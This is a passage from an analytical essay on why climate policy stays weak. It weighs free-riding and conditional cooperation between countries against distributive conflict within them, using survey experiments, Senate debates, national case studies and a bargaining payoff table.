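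Participants raised their own proposal only when the foreign country made a more ambitious pledge with no conditions, and then only slightly. When the foreign country pledged exactly what they had proposed but made the last 10 points conditional, participants lowered their proposal. They seem to have taken the condition as a sign of weak commitment. Whether the foreign country resembled their own made no consistent difference.

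Aklin and colleagues conclude that the public cares less about other countries' actions than scholars assume. The small size of the effects supports this conclusion, but their direction fits it less well. People lowered their answer when the foreign country promised less than they had proposed, which is a mild form of conditional cooperation. Some participants, however, may have just adjusted toward the last number they saw.

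In another experiment, people chose between packages of promises their country could make. They preferred promises without conditions up to 30 percent, the level they had heard was necessary. Above that level, making the last 10 points conditional raised support by about 5 percentage points. So voters may be willing to do what they see as their country's share regardless of what other countries do, and want others to act too only for anything beyond it.

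In the third experiment, participants were less willing to fund a poorer country that made part of its pledge depend on aid, unless it also promised large emissions cuts without aid. More than 120 countries attach some kind of condition to their Paris pledges, and many promise little without help. If these results carry over to real budgets, such pledges reduce taxpayers' support for the aid that the pledges are meant to attract.

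Rich governments have also made their targets conditional on what others do. In 2010 the EU offered to raise its 2020 target from a 20 percent cut below 1990 levels to a 30 percent cut if others made comparable efforts. It decided that they hadn't, and kept the target at 20 percent. Its emissions in 2020 were nevertheless more than 30 percent below their 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

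People may also misjudge those around them. In a study published in 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income each month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 percent of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. Officials may be no more accurate, since delegates at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 guessed that only 37 percent of people worldwide would contribute.

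Saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to contributing, so the true figure is surely below 69 percent. Still, people who thought that others would contribute were more willing to do so themselves. Correcting the mistake might therefore raise support for climate policy by reassuring people about their neighbors, but the tragedy of the commons among states is about governments' confidence in one another.

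### The second American exit

President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement again on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Pledges for 2035 were due that year, so most of the large emitters chose their new targets knowing that the second-largest emitter was leaving. They should have promised less if they cooperate conditionally, or very slightly more if their cuts are strategic substitutes.

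| | What it did after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | Pledged to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute cut |
| European Union | Pledged to reach 66.25 to 72.5 percent below 1990 levels by 2035, and agreed on 90 percent by 2040, with up to 5 points from foreign carbon credits |
| India | Missed the 2025 deadlines for its new pledge, but set its first emission limits for factories in cement, aluminum and other industries |
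| Japan | Pledged to reach 60 percent below 2013 levels by 2035 |
| Australia | Pledged to reach 62 to 70 percent below 2005 levels by 2035 |

No other country had left the Paris Agreement by the time the United States' withdrawal took effect in January 2026. This counts against the idea that a treaty unravels once a major member leaves, although countries give up very little by staying in an agreement that has no penalties.

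The EU seems to have hardly reacted to Trump's election when it set its 2035 pledge. Both ends of the pledged range, 66.25 and 72.5 percent, come from plans made while Biden was president. The lower figure lies on a straight line between the 55 percent cut by 2030 and net zero by 2050 that EU law already required. The upper figure lies on the line from 55 percent in 2030 to 90 percent in 2040, a goal that the European Commission recommended in February 2024. The EU did weaken those plans slightly, by allowing foreign credits and by delaying a carbon price on heating and road fuel by a year, but governments that supported these changes talked mostly about household bills and industry.

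China's target was cautious, and many analysts expected the country to exceed it. Chinese solar and battery companies were already cutting the cost of clean energy at home and looking for customers abroad, so China had reasons to keep expanding clean energy whatever the United States did. In 2025, India reached its 2030 goal of having half of its generating capacity come from sources other than fossil fuels, probably more because solar power was cheap than because of US policy.

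The signs of conditional cooperation are clearer in climate finance. Perry World House's *Climate Cooperation in Transition*, which grew out of an October 2025 workshop, describes a vacuum in leadership, finance and ambition after the American withdrawal and the dismantling of American foreign aid. Other donors did not fill it, and their own pledges have since fallen steeply. But because their budgets are tight, they might have pledged less even if the United States had stayed.

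With only one case, nobody can observe what the same governments would have done had the United States remained. China might have offered 15 percent if Kamala Harris had been president. But the large emitters neither gave up when the United States left nor made up for its absence, and most of them promised roughly what they had already planned.

Some diplomats now want to work around the holdouts. E3G's *Achieving climate cooperation in a fragmented world* (2026) argues that the UN climate convention should do more to support coalitions and bilateral partnerships among willing countries. If Rowan is right that governments match the countries they know best, such groups are more likely to reassure their members than a conference of nearly 200 delegations is.

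Governments still watch foreign competitors closely when a policy would raise costs for their own factories. Canada returns most of the carbon price to industries such as oil and steel because its main trading partners have nothing equivalent.

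## Conflict within countries as a rival explanation

When Canada shields its oil companies from foreign competition, it may be protecting the national interest or giving in to a powerful industry. Aklin and Mildenberger attribute weak climate policy mainly to distributive conflict, the struggle within a country between those who gain from the policy and those who lose. Suppose a climate treaty would bring a country's 100 million voters $6 billion in benefits, after subtracting their higher electricity bills, and cost its coal industry $4 billion. The country would gain $2 billion overall, but each voter would gain only $60, while the 40,000 people who own or work in the mines would lose an average of $100,000 each. The mine owners will hire lobbyists and the miners will hold the treaty against politicians who voted for it, while most other voters have too little at stake to write even a letter.

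The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s that large groups with small individual stakes organize badly because each member can leave the campaigning to others. So the rival explanation also involves free riding, but among a country's own voters.

A free-riding government welcomes emissions cuts by other countries. Yet Legal Planet's *Our Mental Models of Climate Change* (2015) observes that the strongest opponents of climate action have also opposed other people's attempts to cut emissions. Saudi Arabia, for example, tried hard to undermine the IPCC's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. This is obstruction rather than free-riding, because an oil exporter loses customers when other countries burn less oil. But it need not involve domestic conflict, since a Saudi government that cared only about national income might do the same.

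### Oil fields and beach houses

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal houses and fisheries. Assets include workers' skills, so a coal miner who can't easily retrain belongs to the first group.

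In this theory, owners' political power depends on what their assets are worth. A policy that shrinks the coal industry leaves it with less money for lobbying and fewer jobs for politicians to worry about, which makes the next policy easier to pass. Delay has the opposite effect. Some owners also come to support rules they once fought, as carmakers did when they invested in electric models.

Politics becomes harsher when a group could lose everything. In Bełchatów, Poland, for example, the mine and power plants employ 8,000 people in a town of 60,000. Colgan and colleagues call political fights over such stakes "existential" and expect more of them as the climate warms and climate policy advances.

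The political scientist Paterson, replying on the website E-International Relations, doubts that owners of threatened property will ever have much influence, because by the time they feel the danger strongly enough to act, it is too late to save their houses. He argues that the low-lying Netherlands has been fairly tepid on climate, and that emissions per person in the Maldives roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2016 as the islands promoted tourism. He expects the real opposition to fossil fuel companies to come from industries that profit from cutting emissions, such as wind and solar power.

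Germany's experience supports him. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens guaranteed high prices for renewable electricity. The guarantee survived when the Christian Democrats took over the chancellorship in 2005. By then many farmers, whose support the party needed, were earning money from wind turbines.

### Ninety-five senators

Politicians who oppose climate policy often point to countries that are doing less. If that is their real reason, they should become more willing to act when those countries act, but if it is a pretext, they will find another objection.

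The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution, set two conditions for signing what became the Kyoto Protocol. Developing countries had to accept scheduled limits on their emissions in the same period as rich countries, and the treaty could not seriously harm the American economy. The Senate adopted it by 95 votes to 0, about four months before the Kyoto conference.

A self-interested United States would insist on the first condition, because Chinese cuts are what it would get in return for its own. Distributive conflict predicts that coal, car and farm interests would fight the treaty whatever China promised. The debate in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) contains many objections of both kinds.

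Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, called China's exemption a fatal flaw. But he also said that scientists had not established that there was a problem, opposed any trading of emissions, and feared that UN inspectors might shut down American companies. A Chinese promise seems unlikely to have won his vote. Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of miners who would lose their jobs. Estimates of total job losses cited in the debate ranged from 250,000 to 1.5 million, and the highest came from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

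Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, but he believed that people were warming the planet and wanted immediate action. He said developing countries could start with modest limits suited to their incomes. In hearings published in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), he called the resolution a "treaty enhancer". His later behavior suggests he meant it. After President Bush rejected Kyoto, Byrd said in *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response* (2001) that he was disappointed the United States had stayed on the sidelines while 178 countries reached an agreement in Bonn.

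John Kerry of Massachusetts, who voted for the resolution and wanted a treaty, described its sponsors as a "strange hybrid" that included senators who wanted no treaty at all. The resolution was nonbinding, so it committed senators to nothing, and those who wanted a better treaty could vote alongside those who wanted none. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of why the Senate would have rejected Kyoto. President Clinton never submitted the protocol for approval, which would have required two thirds of the Senate.

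### Bush and the power plants

As a candidate in September 2000, George W. Bush promised to require power plants to cut their carbon dioxide emissions. He dropped the promise on 13 March 2001, in a letter to four Republican senators. ABC News' *Bush Reverses Course on Carbon Dioxide* (2001) reported that the decision followed "furious lobbying from the coal industry".

The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001) gives different reasons for two decisions. Bush opposed Kyoto because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would harm the economy. He opposed limits on power plants because they would push utilities from coal to gas and raise electricity prices when California was already short of power. He didn't mention China when discussing the power plant limits.

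Other countries' inaction can't explain why Bush changed his mind about power plants, because governments had agreed to exempt developing countries in 1995, long before he made the promise. Distributive conflict explains the timing better, since a new president was deciding whose support he needed. Bush would have lost the election without West Virginia's five electoral votes. But the California shortages were real and had worsened since the campaign, so a president who didn't need the coal industry's support might also have hesitated.

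Bush may have believed what he said about China and Kyoto. The Paris Agreement later gave American opponents of Kyoto much of what they had asked for, since China and India submit targets on the same schedule as rich countries. The Byrd-Hagel resolution also applied to agreements after Kyoto, but Biniaz notes in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that it is curiously absent from evaluations of the Paris Agreement. Most Republican leaders opposed Paris anyway, though they could still object that China's target was weak and not legally binding.

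### Canada's oil and Canada's dams

Stephen Harper, whose Conservatives governed Canada from 2006 to 2015, called Kyoto a "socialist scheme" in a 2002 letter to supporters. When his government announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, it said that the protocol could not work because it did not cover the United States and China, and that staying in would cost Canadians about C$14 billion.

Part of this concern about other countries was probably sincere. Canada sells about three quarters of its exports to the United States, and Harper's government copied the American target for 2020 and American emission standards for cars. In 2014, when oil prices were falling, he told Parliament that it would be "crazy" to regulate the oil and gas industry unilaterally. But his government had already limited emissions from coal power plants in 2012, before the United States did. Coal supplied only a small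 part of Canada's electricity, while oil was one of its largest exports and the main industry of Alberta, where Harper's party was strongest.

The provinces make a better comparison because they all faced the same foreign governments. British Columbia, which gets most of its electricity from dams, introduced a carbon tax in 2008. Quebec, which also relies on dams, started a permit market in 2013. A province gets an even smaller share of the world's climate benefit than Canada does, so self-interest should lead it to do less than the national government. British Columbia and Quebec did more, and the difference between them and Alberta matches what each province produces.

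### A cheap signature in Australia

John Howard's government signed Kyoto in 1998 but announced in 2002 that it would not ratify, saying that the treaty left out the United States and developing countries and would eliminate Australian jobs. In the United States, Hagel had already cited Australia's expected rejection as a sign that the treaty was failing, in a 2001 speech in the Congressional Record.

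Labor won the Australian election of November 2007, and Kevin Rudd ratified the Kyoto Protocol on the day he became prime minister. The United States was still outside it, and China still had no binding target. If America's absence had been the real obstacle, it should have stopped Rudd too. Only the Australian government had changed, which fits an explanation based on distributive conflict within countries.

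Ratifying required little of Australia, however. Its target allowed emissions to rise to 8 percent above their 1990 level, and less land clearing had already put the country on course to meet it, so even a free rider could have ratified. Australia's carbon price is a harder test because it imposed costs on coal-fired power. A Labor government introduced it in July 2012 at 23 Australian dollars a ton, and a conservative government repealed it two years later. Between those two events, China opened its first trial carbon markets. Australia therefore did less just as its largest trading partner was starting to do more, which is the opposite of what conditional cooperation predicts.

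### Reversal in Washington, a tax on Danish cows

The free-riding model may explain why American climate policy is weak on average, but it can't explain why policy swings so far when the presidency changes hands, since an election doesn't change America's share of climate damage.

In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credit for buying electric cars, effective that September, and sharply shortened the credits for wind and solar farms. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for limiting cars' emissions. In May 2025, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay open, citing a risk of power shortages. By the end of September the net cost was about $80 million, according to the plant's owner. Free riding explains why a country would refuse to pay for emissions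 cuts that mostly help foreigners, but not why it would pay to avoid a cut.

The administration also worked against cuts elsewhere. In October 2025 it threatened governments with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions if they voted for a worldwide charge on ships' emissions, and delegates postponed the decision for a year. American importers would have paid some of that charge, so the threats were partly self-interested. But a government that wanted to free-ride would have had some reason to welcome the cuts.

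Trump justified leaving the Paris Agreement by saying that China pollutes with impunity. In September 2025 he told the UN that climate change was a "con job", a day before China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions. Someone who thinks climate change is a con wouldn't cut emissions just because China did, so his complaint about China looks like a pretext.

The theory of asset values explains this case only moderately well. Most of the clean energy factories planned under President Biden's subsidies were in Republican districts, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. Yet nearly all of those still in the House voted for the 2025 law, putting party loyalty ahead of local investment. Concentrated interests did do better than scattered ones, as the theory predicts. Battery manufacturers kept their credits into the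 2030s, with restrictions on Chinese suppliers, while millions of potential car buyers lost theirs within three months.

Two farming countries made opposite decisions on farm emissions in June 2024. Denmark's government agreed with farmers, unions, industry and conservationists to tax livestock emissions from 2030, and a large majority in parliament backed the plan that November. After a deduction, farmers will pay about $18 a ton at first and about $45 by 2035. A fund of roughly $6 billion will help pay to turn farmland into forest and wetland. New Zealand's new government dropped its predecessor's plan to make farmers pay for their emissions.

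Denmark and New Zealand each produce less than 0.2 percent of the world's emissions. If a country bore that share of the damage and counted only its own climate benefit, the EPA's global figure would imply a carbon price below 50 cents a ton. Only New Zealand's decision fits that calculation. Distributive conflict can explain both decisions, because Danish farmers received compensation and dairy farming matters more to New Zealand's economy. But the power of Danish farmers could have explained a Danish refusal just as easily. Unless researchers measure each side's power before a decision, the theory can fit almost any result.

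### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments but must also satisfy the legislators, industries and voters who can block a deal at home. A deal is possible only if domestic groups in both countries will accept it.

A narrow range can help a negotiator, who can say that the legislature won't approve anything less. Byrd hoped his resolution would strengthen the American team in this way. It didn't persuade developing countries, and Clinton's negotiators accepted a treaty they knew the Senate would reject.

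The two-country game shows how the explanations combine. In that game, a cut costs $6 billion and is worth $4 billion to each country. Suppose coal owners and workers bear $4 billion of the cost and voters pay the other $2 billion in higher bills. The table gives the gains in one country, in billions of dollars.

| | Voters | Coal industry | Country as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries cut | +6 | −4 | +2 |
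| Only this country cuts | +2 | −4 | −2 |

If both countries cut emissions, each gains overall, but the coal industry can block the cuts if it controls enough votes. In the US Senate, 34 of the 100 members can stop a treaty. The solution is to buy the industry's consent. If voters pay the industry $4.4 billion, it comes out $0.4 billion ahead and voters still gain $1.6 billion.

If only this country cuts emissions, it has no net gain to share. The coal industry would need at least $4 billion in compensation, and voters would gain only $2 billion, so no payment can satisfy both. If the coal lobby were defeated, the cut would still be bad for the country, but voters might approve it because others would bear most of the cost. A government can therefore cut emissions more than the national interest requires if the domestic groups that lose from the cut are weak enough.

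Defenders of the collective action account can reply that the coal industry often wins because the nation keeps so little of the benefit. If this country received the whole $8 billion benefit of its cut, its voters would gain $6 billion from acting alone and could afford to compensate the industry. Because half the benefit goes abroad, the voters opposing the industry have only a third as much at stake. If a country kept only 1 percent of the benefit, its voters would lose money too, and the industry would need little lobbying to block the cut.

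Both accounts can therefore be true of the same decision. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, combines them by arguing that fossil fuel producers, who face concentrated costs, either pass these costs on to consumers or lobby to prevent climate policy, with the result that every country defects. Much of the evidence also fits either account. For instance, free permits for European steelmakers may stop factories from moving to China or reward a strong lobby, and probably do both.

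In *Information and Climate (In)action*, Melnick (2025) uses a formal model to show how companies can prevent climate policy by misleading the public, even when politicians and voters want the same thing. Voters know that the companies are biased but still can't be sure that action is worthwhile, so a politician who acts risks losing office. Companies mislead most when people see the danger as moderate. If people see little danger, there is no policy to stop, and if they see great danger, misleading them becomes too expensive.

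Exxon's record roughly follows this pattern. In 1982 one of its scientists reported "unanimous agreement" among scientists about the effect of carbon dioxide. In the late 1990s the company's pamphlets rejected climate science, and in 2014 it publicly acknowledged the risks. In Melnick's model, governments also learn from one another's policies, so a campaign that prevents action in one country makes others less likely to act. But the model assumes that action in one country encourages action elsewhere, so it isn't evidence that this happens.

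### Penalties for holdouts, payments for losers

If the main obstacle is that governments rely on one another's cuts, the remedies are monitoring, treaties with penalties and climate clubs. If the main obstacle is domestic opposition, governments need to weaken or compensate opponents, or build up industries that gain from cutting emissions.

Compensation has worked in some places. In 2018 Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions to close most of the country's coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and investment in mining areas. Diane Bolet and colleagues found in a 2024 study that the party then gained votes there relative to similar areas. Germany promised its coal regions up to €40 billion when it decided to stop burning coal by 2038.

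These payments have drawbacks. Colgan and colleagues point out that an industry has reason to refuse a payment if it expects a better offer later. Taxpayers may also resent rewarding companies that caused the damage. Subsidies for clean industries create supporters, but the American reversal shows that a new government can end the subsidies before those supporters are strong enough to defend them.

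The right remedy also depends on which row of the table a country is in. A country that would gain from a treaty but has a powerful coal lobby needs a way to pay off or outvote the lobby, and watching its neighbors' emissions more closely won't help. A country that would lose by acting alone needs other countries to cut their emissions too, or to pay for part of its cut. Even then, it may have to compensate its coal towns before its legislature will approve the deal.
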